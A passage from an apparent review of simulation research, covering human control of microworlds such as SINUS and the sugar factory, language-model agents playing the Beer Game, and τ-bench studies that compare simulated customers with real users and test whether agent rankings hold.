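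Brehmer and Elg tested whether players rely on how often each kind of fire occurs. They gave 46 students 60 practice fires. For some students, 80 per cent of the fires needed one unit and the rest needed two, while for others the shares were reversed. Brehmer and Elg then tested them on equal numbers of both kinds. The students did not learn to estimate the time constants, but they didn't rely much on frequency either. They mostly sent more units than necessary, a strategy Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry".

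Delays also cause trouble in much smaller systems. Funke describes a simulated cold store where 54 students had to control the temperature with a single wheel, which acted only after a delay. About a fifth succeeded. Many of the others changed the setting as soon as they saw a result, before the last change had taken effect. Some of the successful students couldn't put into words the rules they were using. (Sterman found similar difficulties in people who ordered stock under delay.)

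These results are all averages, so they don't show whether the people who do best without a delay also do best with one. The ban on early moves is a reason to doubt it. Players who can spread out their units early need foresight about where to place them, while players who can't have to estimate how far a fire will spread. These may be different skills, but none of these studies compared the same people under both rules.

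### Autonomous change and side effects

To vary one property at a time, Funke (1993), in *Microworlds Based on Linear Equation Systems*, used SINUS, a simulated planet whose creatures have nonsense names. The player sets the numbers of three species each week (Ölschen, Mukern and Raskeln) and tries to control three others (Gaseln, Schmorken and Sisen). The rules are:

*next Gaseln = a × Gaseln + 10 × Ölschen + b × Sisen*

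*next Schmorken = Schmorken + 3 × Raskeln + c × Sisen*

*next Sisen = d × Sisen + 2 × Mukern + 0.5 × Raskeln*

The letters *a* and *d* control autonomous change. If *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the player sets no Ölschen, 1,600 Gaseln remain 1,600. If *a* is 1.1, they grow to about 3,100 in seven weeks, and the player has to set Ölschen to −16 just to keep them level. (The program allows negative settings.)

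The letters *b* and *c* produce side effects. Suppose that *c* is 0.2 and there are 900 Schmorken and 300 Sisen. Setting Raskeln to −1 removes three Schmorken, but the Sisen add 60, so the number of Schmorken rises to 957. A player could easily conclude that Schmorken multiply by themselves. Funke cites Müller's finding that people often adopt simple but wrong explanations like this, which fit the numbers they have seen.

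Participants explored the planet for four blocks and then tried to reach given target numbers in a fifth. They also drew diagrams of what affected what. Funke ran one experiment on autonomous change with 24 men doing civilian service, and one on side effects with 24 male students. In both, eight people worked with each version. The control error below is based on the logarithm of the distance from the targets, so lower is better:

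| Number of effects in the system | Control error, autonomous change | Control error, side effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.86 | 2.39 |
| One | 3.70 | 2.86 |
| Two | 5.18 | 4.72 |

Two autonomous changes made control harder, while a single one made no visible difference. The quality of the diagrams did not differ significantly with the number of autonomous changes. Side effects made both control and the diagrams worse. Funke concludes that people detect autonomous change more easily than side effects but find it hard to control.

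This conclusion needs more data. With eight people per version, each experiment had only about an even chance of detecting even a large effect, so the lack of a difference in the first set of diagrams is weak evidence that there was no effect. Funke also accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm instead of the usual 5. The averages are uncertain too. Both figures in the middle row of the table come from the same system (*a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.2, *d* = 0.9), yet one group's error was 3.70 and the other's was 2.86. The groups had different people and different rules for exploring, and these differences mattered more than adding the first autonomous change or side effect.

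Neither experiment tested whether the order of the players changes, since each person saw only one version.

Another experiment with SINUS compared control with stated knowledge. Sixteen of 32 students explored the planet themselves, and each of the other 16 watched a recording of one explorer's weeks. The explorers later controlled the system better than the watchers but drew somewhat poorer diagrams. Students who had to predict the next week's numbers drew better diagrams than those who did not. Still, people with better diagrams generally controlled the planet better.

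### Diagrams and familiar names

Showing players how a system works may change which abilities matter. In an early Tailorshop study of 70 students, Putz-Osterloh and Lüer found that intelligence was linked to performance only if players had a diagram of how the variables were connected. Hussy and Granzow later found that intelligence correlated with performance only when the system was transparent and had few variables.

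Putz-Osterloh and Lüer took this as a criticism of intelligence tests, which, unlike most real problems, present all the necessary information. But noise could produce the same pattern. Funke points out in *Dealing with Dynamic Systems* that players who understand a system consistently end up near the target, while those who guess can end up almost anywhere. If hiding the diagram makes more people guess, it also makes the scores less reliable.

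Some invented numbers show how far this could go. Suppose that the true correlation between intelligence and performance is 0.6 in both groups, and that the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.85. If game scores have a reliability of 0.6 with the diagram and 0.2 without it, the expected correlations are

*0.6 × √(0.85 × 0.6) = 0.43* and *0.6 × √(0.85 × 0.2) = 0.25.*

With 35 people in each group, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant. The first correlation would reach that threshold and the second would not, although intelligence matters equally in both versions. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the reliability of both versions and test whether the two correlations differ.

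Telling people how the variables are connected can also raise their average performance. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* reports that, among people managing simulated software projects, those who received cognitive feedback performed best. Cognitive feedback is information about relations within the task, not only about results.

Changing the names of a simulation's variables can change how people approach it, even when the equations stay the same. Hesse gave people a simulation of a nomadic tribe in the Sahel, with variables labelled by either meaningful names or letters. People who saw the meaningful names asked more pointed questions and organised their actions better. When the variables had only letters, more intelligent people tended to perform better. This may be because reasoning matters more when people can't rely on what they already know, as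 the results from the Berlin students also suggest.

Names can also affect effort. Hesse, Spies and Lüer had students manage an epidemic in a small town, called influenza for one group and smallpox for the other. The equations were identical, but the smallpox group worked harder, recognised effective measures more readily and achieved better results.

Familiar names can also mislead. Funke interviewed 32 students about environmental damage from used oil and built a simulation from the connections that most of them named. In a second version, he reversed two of the four effects that players could use, so that the system contradicted common beliefs. Eighty other students each worked with one version. Those with the reversed effects drew poorer diagrams (0.17 against 0.31 on Funke's index). Among the students who had to control all four results, the average control error was 8.28 with the reversed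 effects and 4.10 without them.

Funke compared only averages here, but the ranking of players probably also changes between versions, because firm, conventional ideas about pollution help a player in one and hurt in the other. Of all the properties in these experiments, names give the best reason to expect a high score to mean different things in different versions.

### Fixed and changing targets

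In a second experiment with the sugar factory, Buchner and colleagues looked at more than averages. They had 81 students play three blocks of 20 trials. One group kept the same target throughout, while the other got a new target in each block.

The group with changing targets saw more combinations of output and workforce, 39.5 on average against 31.1. Buchner and colleagues expected this group to answer more questions correctly, but it answered fewer, 8.2 out of 24 against 9.7. It was also on target less often in the last block, in 6.3 trials against 7.8.

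With a fixed target, students who had seen more combinations controlled the factory less well (a correlation of −0.47) but answered more questions correctly (0.33). With changing targets, the correlations were −0.20 and −0.22. In groups of about 40, chance could easily produce the difference in the correlations with control, but would rarely produce the difference in the correlations with correct answers. So changing the target probably affected both how many questions students answered correctly and how this related to the number of combinations they had seen. It is unclear whether it also changed how that number related to control.

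One reason may be that the groups learned different things. Students with changing targets correctly answered 27 per cent of questions about combinations they had met and 38 per cent of questions about combinations they had not met. They were relatively good at questions about extreme settings, such as the maximum workforce, where output goes to its limit. They seem to have remembered a few simple rules and little about particular trials.

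The effect of the number of targets can also depend on how the screen presents information. In the used-oil simulation, students with two targets drew better diagrams if they saw numbers (0.38) than if they saw a graphical display (0.08). With four targets, students drew better diagrams if they saw the graphical display (0.36) than if they saw numbers (0.14). A researcher who tested only one display would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about how the number of targets affects learning.

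Participants in these experiments were always told the target, so the results don't show what happens when people have to decide for themselves what counts as success, as the mayors of Lohhausen partly did.

### How a simulator can distort its scores

Many features of a simulator are choices that its developer could have made differently. Größler, in *Methodological Issues of Using Business Simulators in Teaching and Research*, gives the example of a company's image and its market share. No accepted equation describes how one affects the other, so the result depends on the modeller's knowledge and judgement. Funke, in *Computer-based Testing and Training with Scenarios from Complex Problem-solving Research*, criticises the Tailorshop for leaving out competitors and for its error with the vans. A player who knows how real companies work could therefore be at a disadvantage.

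The definition of success can be just as arbitrary. Funke asks what it would mean to add up a town's employees, its energy use and the money in its bank. If developers change how these are weighted, different mayors will rank highest even though nothing in the town has changed.

Starting states and early decisions can also determine much of the result. Some simulators have dead ends, where players recognise their mistake but can no longer correct it. In many early studies, people could not explore before scoring began, so someone who experimented to learn about the system could ruin it permanently. Brehmer and Elg scored only the first commands given for each fire, because these largely decide what follows. If those commands are right, the fire goes out without further work, but if they are wrong, a long struggle usually begins.

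After a few decisions, two players may face quite different problems. One might be managing a rich company while the other tries to save a bankrupt one, yet researchers compare their final scores as if they had taken the same test. Streufert and colleagues avoided this by fixing many of the events in advance, while players still believed that their decisions caused them. This makes scores easier to compare, but a microworld is supposed to test whether people can control a system that responds to them, and fixing the events removes much of that test.

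A related mistake is to treat a difficult system as a complex one. Complexity depends on the system itself, including how many variables and connections it has, while difficulty depends on who is trying to control it. The sugar factory has only one input and one output, yet most people miss the target on most trials. Adding units to the fire-fighting task made it more complex but hardly more difficult. A low average score is therefore not evidence that a simulation tests complex problem solving. Größler adds that if a system is too complex, people fall back on trial and error, and their scores are no longer valid measures of control.

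### Predictions for agent sandboxes

If agents resemble people in this respect, small changes to a sandbox should alter their scores even when its description stays almost the same. Longer delays and more change that happens without the agent acting should lower the average score. They may also change how agents rank, but the human experiments don't establish this because they rarely compared the order of players. The ranking seems more likely to change when a developer replaces familiar names with neutral ones or makes familiar things behave in unfamiliar ways, since agents can then rely less on what they learned in training.

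Agents make this easier to test than people do. A tester can give every agent both versions of a sandbox and clear its memory in between. Suppose that agent A earns $10,000 and agent B $9,000 in the original version, but that A earns $5,000 and B $6,000 when deliveries take longer. A's lead has changed by

*(10,000 − 9,000) − (5,000 − 6,000) = $2,000.*

If each of the four averages has a standard error of $500, the standard error of this change is √(4 × 500²), or $1,000. The change is then twice its standard error, which is only borderline evidence that the ranking depends on the delay. Testers who check only whether the order has reversed will often mistake noise for a real shift.

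The sugar factory task also suggests that an agent may control a system well but answer questions about it poorly, or the reverse. Testers therefore shouldn't substitute an agent's explanation for its results. When they do ask questions, they should record which situations the agent encountered, because an agent that found a good setting early may have seen little of the system.

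## AI agents in a simulation built for people: the Beer Game

People and AI agents usually take different tests, which makes their results hard to compare, but both have played the Beer Game. Students and managers have played this supply-chain simulation for more than 60 years, and since 2025 several research groups have had language models run the same supply chain. The game is difficult mostly because of delays, which many players also failed to cope with in the fire-fighting and cold-store experiments. It is therefore a good way to test whether agents have the same difficulty.

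### How a small rise in demand grows

The game has four positions. A retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew. Players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs 1.00. The team tries to minimize its total costs.

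At the start, each player has 12 cases in stock, and four cases a week move through the chain. From week 5 until the end, customers buy eight cases a week.

Suppose that every player follows this rule, rounding up where necessary:

*order = latest incoming order + ½ × (12 − stock)*

Undelivered cases count as negative stock. The orders are then:

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
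|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 13 | 26 | 31 | 25 |

In week 5, the retailer receives four cases and sells eight, so its stock falls from 12 to 8 and it orders 8 + 2 = 10. The wholesaler gets this order a week later, its stock falls to 6, and it orders 10 + 3 = 13. The distributor then orders 18, and the factory brews 25. Customer demand rose by four cases a week but the factory's output rose by 21, and this amplification up the supply chain is called the bullwhip effect.

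The rule also leaves out the supply line, the goods a player has ordered but not yet received. By week 8, the retailer has 2 cases in stock and 26 on order. The next three weeks of demand will use 24 of these 28 cases, so an order of 8 would bring the stock back to 12. The rule uses only the 2 cases in stock to set the order, which comes to 13.

### What people do

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; journal version 1989), Sterman collected the records of 48 games over four years. He dropped the games with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. If confused teams also kept worse records, this selection made people's play look better than it was.

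The teams' costs were still ten times those of a computer using the best version of a simple ordering rule and only the information the players had. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once.

Sterman then estimated, for each player, a rule of this form:

*order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)*

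Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the supply line (goods ordered but not yet received) that the player takes into account. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. Sterman compares players who neglect the supply line to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter walks past because the first hasn't come yet.

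In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told players how customer demand would vary and removed other good reasons for uneven orders. The bullwhip effect remained, which suggests that large orders aren't just sensible insurance against not knowing what customers will do.

### Language models against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four positions to copies of the same language model and ran each version of the game 30 times. For comparison, they had results from 12 games that student teams at Georgia Tech played in 2024 and 2025. They excluded one of the 12 as an anomaly because its costs came to 208,920.

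The researchers varied four things. They compared models, gave each agent a spending limit, reworded its goal, and added an "orchestrator" that passed on information such as current customer demand. These are some of the average costs for a game of 20 weeks:

| Who played | Average cost | Against the students' mean (3,207) | Against the students' median (1,735) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | +121% | +309% |
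| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | −33% | +23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | −35% | +20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with spending limit and demand data | 1,063 | −67% | −39% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | −77% | −58% |
| Qwen-3 4B, with spending limit and demand data | 652 | −80% | −62% |

(The paper's text calls the last model Qwen-3 4B, but its detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B.) *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reported a best result of 67 per cent.

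The student average is an unreliable baseline. Four of the 11 teams had costs between about 4,700 and 8,800, which pulled the mean far above the median. The other seven teams had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average. The standard error of the students' mean is about 900, so GPT-5 mini's advantage of 1,065 could easily be due to chance.

The 67 and 80 per cent figures are also problematic because these agents had two kinds of help that the students lacked. The agents knew the current customer demand, which only the retailer knows in the ordinary game, and they had a spending limit. In a later experiment with Qwen-3 4B, the researchers set this limit at twice the total customer demand, which no company knows in advance. Qwen-3 4B's result without help is therefore the strongest evidence that a model can beat student teams.

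Some of the help had mixed effects. A spending limit cut costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, because it stopped agents from ordering huge amounts when they ran short. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of it helped GPT-4o mini, but the stronger models did worse than when they saw only current demand. In Long and colleagues' own figures, asking for a low weighted average of backlog and holding costs, instead of low total costs, raised Qwen's average from 728 to 1,236. This contradicts their claim that rewording the goal hardly mattered for stronger models.

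### Instability between runs

The same model's results varied considerably from run to run, which the averages don't show. In 30 runs of a 25-week game without help, GPT-5 mini averaged a cost of 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. The standard deviation was 45 per cent of the mean for GPT-5 mini, 52 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 26 per cent for Qwen-3 4B. Customer demand was identical in every run, so the differences came from the models, as some of them do in Vending-Bench.

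To see where this instability builds up, Long and colleagues compare the orders that one position places in the same week of different runs. Their measure is

*variance of a position's orders across runs / variance of its customer's orders across runs*

Suppose that in week 15 of three runs, the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 5, 8 and 11. Both order 8 cases on average, but the variance across runs is 1 for the retailer and 9 for the wholesaler, so instability grows ninefold from one position to the next. The researchers call this growth the agent bullwhip. They also measure it over time by dividing a position's variance in one week by its variance the week before.

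Across the runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely differed, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a great deal. The spread for each position also tended to widen as the game went on. The same pattern appeared even when customers bought four cases every week.

An agent doesn't have to neglect the supply line for this to happen. Long and colleagues analyse a chain in which every player counts all the goods on order and aims for a stock that covers θ weeks of forecast demand. The forecast gives weight λ to the latest order and the rest to the previous forecast. At each step up the chain, the variance grows by a factor of at least

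*1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)*

With θ at 4 and λ at 0.2, the factor is about 3.3. It approaches 1 as λ approaches 0, because a player who doesn't revise the forecast has no reason to overreact. A bullwhip effect alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has made the mistake Sterman described.

The researchers tried to remove the instability by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer. This did not help, and they conclude that the models lack a sound ordering policy, so asking again mostly repeats the same poor reasoning. Training Qwen-3 4B further, on randomly varying demand, worked much better. Its average cost in the standard game fell from 1,585 to 952, and the standard deviation fell from 26 to 13 per cent of the mean.

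This worked only when the training used all four positions together. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on its own costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training. An agent that does well on its own measure can apparently make things worse for the others.

### Whether agents neglect the supply line

Two studies from 2026 estimated how much weight agents give to goods on order. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in 20-period games with customer demand drawn at random from 0 to 8, and ran each setup 32 times. In every setup, agents gave goods on order less weight than goods in stock, as people do. The researchers report how consistent this difference was but not how large.

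They also compared the agents with people who had played at two American universities. The median variance of orders was 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the two groups of people, so typical games were not very different. The mean variance was 29 to 58 for the agents but 1,148 and 8,434 for the people, because a few human players placed enormous orders. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used older language models to repeat nine experiments on business decisions and found something similar. The models often reproduced the main effect but not the spread of human answers.

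Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning model into a supply chain of weaker models. As wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, it lowered its own costs but raised the total for the chain. Scoring only that agent's costs would miss the increase. The result matches what Long and colleagues found when they trained each position separately.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested newer models set to low reasoning effort. Their supply chain has an importer instead of a distributor, and a typhoon may close the port the importer's goods come through. On day 11 of 40, all four companies read that the port has a 50 per cent chance of closing on day 17 for three days. On day 15, an update either raises the chance to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30 per cent. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer can prepare only on days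 11 and 12.

The researchers compared the agents with a fixed rule that restores stock plus supply line to the same target every day. The importer would lose about 12 units of supply in a closure, so a 50 per cent chance of closure means an expected loss of about 6 units. In the simulations, the cheapest response was to raise the importer's target by only half the expected loss and change nothing elsewhere. On the agents' ten demand sequences, this saved about 8 units of cost per run.

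| Model | Share of supply line counted | Cost without typhoon trouble, against the fixed rule | Effect of warnings on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | +4% | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | +16% | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | +44% | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | +77% | +169 |

The warnings raised average costs for all four models, though the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Sol, Opus and Sonnet ordered about two to four times as many extra units as an ordering rule that covers the whole expected loss. Even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler drained the importer's stock when the importer couldn't refill it, and the importer ordered even more while the port was closed.

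Sterman's finding therefore applies to agents, but not to all of them equally. Three of these four models counted more of the supply line than his players did, and Sonnet counted less. These results don't show that longer delays hurt agents as they hurt people, because none of these studies compared the same agents under short and long delays with everything else unchanged. Joo and colleagues lengthened the shipping delay, but only for the fixed rules.

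It is also unclear whether telling agents what is on its way would help. Joo and colleagues showed each agent its supply line every day, but Sonnet still largely ignored it. Long and colleagues report that such information helped their agents little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

### Why the studies disagree about the bullwhip effect

In Jiang and colleagues' games, the variance of orders grew by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain. The models that Joo and colleagues tested showed no such amplification in games without typhoon disruptions. On average, their orders varied less than customer demand at every position. This was true even of Sonnet, which ignored most of its supply line, because it corrected less than a tenth of a shortfall each day, whereas Sterman's players corrected about a quarter each week. In Sterman's formula, a low α limits the damage from a low β because the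 agent reacts weakly to everything. The drawback of Sonnet's caution was that it held too much stock.

Joo and colleagues used newer models than Jiang and colleagues did. They also asked the models to minimise the costs of the whole chain, whereas Jiang and colleagues had each agent minimise its own. Either change could explain the difference in results. Demand and starting stocks don't explain it, because they were the same in both studies.

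Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, reports far larger amplification. She used three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in a game where the supplier's plant sometimes burns down. The retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, and the supplier's varied 13 to 179 times as much. The agents often ordered nothing for a period or two and then placed a large order, although the game gave them no reason to save up orders.

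Part of the gap arises because both studies measure amplification as the variance of orders divided by the variance of customer demand. Suppose an agent orders twice the average demand every other period and nothing in between. In the typhoon study, where demand averages 4, it orders 0, 8, 0, 8, with a variance of 16. Demand has a variance of about 6.7, so the ratio is 2.4. In Amar's game, where demand is 12 plus or minus 3, the agent orders 0, 24, 0, 24, with a variance of 144. If every whole number from 9 to 15 is equally likely, demand has a variance of only 4, so the ratio is 36, which is 15 times as high for the same behaviour.

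Amar's most useful result came from replaying games with the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values. The seed sets customer demand but does not control the model's own randomness. When GPT-6 Luna replayed one game, the factory's amplification went from 6.9 to 113.4. In another pair of games, the supplier's amplification went from 8.0 to 134.2.

Luna's factory orders were about six times as variable with the fire in the second set of games, but the fire hardly seemed to matter in the first. Three seeds are too few to show much about how Luna responds to a fire. Small differences can also grow when one person runs the whole simulation. Sterman (1988), in *Deterministic Chaos in an Experimental Economic System*, estimated the rules that people used in an investment game, and about 40 per cent of those rules produced lasting cycles or chaos.

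Some of the variation in DeepSeek's orders came from technical failures. In the first set of games, 22 of its 288 requests failed, mostly because the model reached its output limit before finishing. The program recorded each failure as an order of zero, which made the agent look more erratic than it was. Amar now reports failed requests separately from decisions.

### Skill or recall

Textbooks and business courses describe the Beer Game and its solution, so this material is very likely in language models' training data. An agent could do better in the game by recalling that demand jumps from four to eight and stays there, which would be useless in any other supply chain. It could also do better by recalling the standard advice to set a target for stock plus supply line and order up to it. That advice is worth knowing, and a trained inventory manager would use it too, but a good result that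 relies on it is weaker evidence that the agent can work out an unfamiliar system.

Long and colleagues did little to rule out either kind of recall. Their prompt names the game in its first sentence, and they used the standard jump in demand. In their earlier article, they note that newer reasoning models often applied the order-up-to policy, while older models often couldn't give a coherent reason for their orders.

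Still, recall can't fully explain these results. Qwen-3 4B cut its costs by 40 per cent after practising, so its earlier reading had left plenty of room for improvement. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o access to written knowledge during the game, but the model struggled to use it. Having the right text was therefore not enough to play well, at least for this older model. Prompts that people refined in a structured dialogue with the model lowered costs and made orders steadier.

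Several studies changed the game in ways that should make recall less useful. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) raises demand from 100 to 400 units in week 2 and puts one agent among three partners that follow fixed formulas. An agent would gain nothing from remembering the original game's jump from four to eight. But the order-up-to policy works at any scale, so this change can't show whether an agent recalled the policy or worked it out.

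Joo and colleagues do not mention the Beer Game in their prompt, to limit recall. Their GPT-6.1 Terra chain still came within 4 per cent of the fixed rule's cost, so good control does not depend on having the name in the prompt. The model may still have recognised the game, because the chain kept its four positions, its usual costs and the starting stock of 12. The typhoon warnings were the unfamiliar part, and no model benefited from them on average.

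Amar changed the rules more thoroughly. Customers don't wait for missing goods, companies can't spend more cash than they have, and no order can exceed one truckload. In five of six model-condition combinations, the agents' chain scored lower than chains run by simple scripted policies. Agents relying on a remembered strategy that no longer fitted would be expected to do badly. But these were small models, and Amar did not test them in the standard game, so they might have done badly there too.

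A better test would give the same model four versions of the game, named or unnamed, each with standard or altered rules. If costs rose when the name was removed, the original score would partly reflect the model's recognition of the game. If costs stayed low in the unnamed game with altered rules, that would be good evidence that the model can control a new system. With results as variable as GPT-5 mini's, each version would need about 40 runs for a 20 per cent difference in cost to reach twice its standard error.

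## Experiments that replace simulated users or alter the agent sandbox

In the Beer Game, an agent's costs depended on its spending limit, the wording of its goal and the information it received. Researchers have run similar experiments on other agent sandboxes, keeping the agent's model the same while replacing simulated customers with people, swapping the harness or altering the environment. As with microworlds, a change that lowers every score equally is less worrying than one that changes the ranking.

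### How τ-bench tests a customer-service agent

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. One language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has to help. The customer's model receives private instructions. In one task, for example, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

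The agent doesn't see these instructions, so it must find out what the customer wants. It receives a policy, which limits what it may do for customers, and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. As Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation*, a program then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The agent passes only if the two are identical and its messages contained all the information the customer needed.

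A later version, τ²-bench, added telecom tasks in which the customer also acts, for instance by turning off airplane mode on a phone. *ARGUS* (2026) describes τ³-bench as a corrected version of τ²-bench.

The simulated customer is part of the test's dynamics, because each reply determines what the agent must handle next. For example, a customer who volunteers an order number removes a step the agent would otherwise have to take.

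### People in the customer's place

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer, with about 40 in each of eight groups and 22 in the ninth. Each person completed four of 18 shopping tasks with the same agent, GPT-4o.

To choose the tasks, the researchers first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the agent's average on the chosen tasks with the simulated customer was 50 per cent. With the American participants it was 45.2 per cent.

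These averages are close, but the differences are larger within groups of tasks. On tasks it had never solved in simulation, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs (60 per cent), it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with people. Some of the first difference probably comes from how the researchers selected the tasks, because an agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task still fails all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Selection doesn't explain the second difference. GPT-4o solved about 68 per cent of all the shopping tasks with this simulated customer, so its success rate on the 60 per cent tasks should, if anything, have been slightly higher on a second try.

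The agent also succeeded more often with white customers who spoke Standard American English (50.6 per cent of the time) than with Black customers who spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covered all 165 tasks. It collected three conversations per task from 451 people in the United States and compared them with conversations by 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. With 495 human conversations, the standard error of the 63.6 per cent figure is about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

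Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than human users did. Four models trained to imitate people made it look worse. The researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

The customers simulated by GPT-4o were more talkative and more cooperative than the human ones. People used three words or fewer in 29.0 per cent of their turns, compared with 1.0 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used a politeness marker such as "please" in 49.0 per cent of its turns, compared with 15.3 per cent for people. In one attempt to return an air purifier, the person answered a request for details with just a name and a ZIP code, and took eight turns in all. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.

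Better instructions for the simulator may not solve this. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, but it also expressed uncertainty far too often. Its score on their User-Sim Index, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a simulator matches people, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The best of the newer simulators in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reached 73.1 on airline tasks, still well below the 90.7 that people scored.

 

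### Whether the order of agents holds

Neither study shows whether simulated customers change how agents rank, because in each study people talked to only one agent. A simulator that helped every agent equally would inflate all the scores without changing the ranking.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared nine agents that build things such as web apps and games with a user. They ranked the agents by real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent. They then had six simulators replay 351 other sessions, and ranked the agents again by the simulated reactions. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ (the name has nothing to do with the benchmark):

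*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs*

Nine agents form 36 pairs. The simulator that ranked them best reached 0.67, which means six reversed pairs if there were no ties. The simulator with the best overall score in the evaluation reached 0.44, or ten reversed pairs on the same assumption. A random ranking would reach at least 0.44 about 6 per cent of the time. Some of the reversed pairs may have been nearly tied, but the simulators also missed plain differences in quality. One simulated user answered "perfect" both to an agent that delivered a logo and banner and to one that delivered only prompts for making them.

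Simulators need to be checked against people even when they agree with each other. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage emotions, two simulators each favoured their own model. With those models left out, the simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other. Their correlations with a ranking by human judges were only 0.82 and 0.70.

Other studies swapped one simulated user for another. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) paired GPT-5.5 as the agent with seven simulated customers on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent, depending on the customer. The customers' most common mistake was to give information before the agent asked for it. This mistake barely changed the agent's success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations, so two agents can get the same score for different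 amounts of work.

When several agents are compared, their ranking often stays the same after the simulated user is replaced. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four agents with three simulated customers on τ²-bench. One agent's score on shopping tasks rose from 57.0 to 80.7 per cent when the customer changed, yet the same agent led those tasks with every customer, and the ranking of all four on telecom tasks never changed. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), six role-playing models kept the same ranking under three simulated users. Their scores ranged from about 62 to 93, though, and a change of user would not easily reorder models that far apart.

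Larger changes do reorder agents. *J-tau* (2026) compares two Japanese versions of the benchmark, which give the simulated customer different instructions. On shopping tasks, gpt-oss-120b beat Kimi-K3 by 75.7 to 49.1 per cent in one version and lost by 62.9 to 69.0 in the other. The difference between them moved by

*(75.7 − 49.1) − (62.9 − 69.0) = 32.7 points,*

about seven times its standard error. The versions differ in more than the customer's instructions, so the cause is uncertain, but chance is not a plausible one.

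*XYEval* (2026) added misleading suggestions to τ²-bench. These are its results on the airline tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | With misleading suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.8 rose from third to first, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from joint first to joint last. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the shift between the two models is little more than twice its standard error. However, Opus also gained on Gemini 3.7 Flash in the shopping and telecom tasks, so luck is a less likely explanation.

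### Swapping the harness

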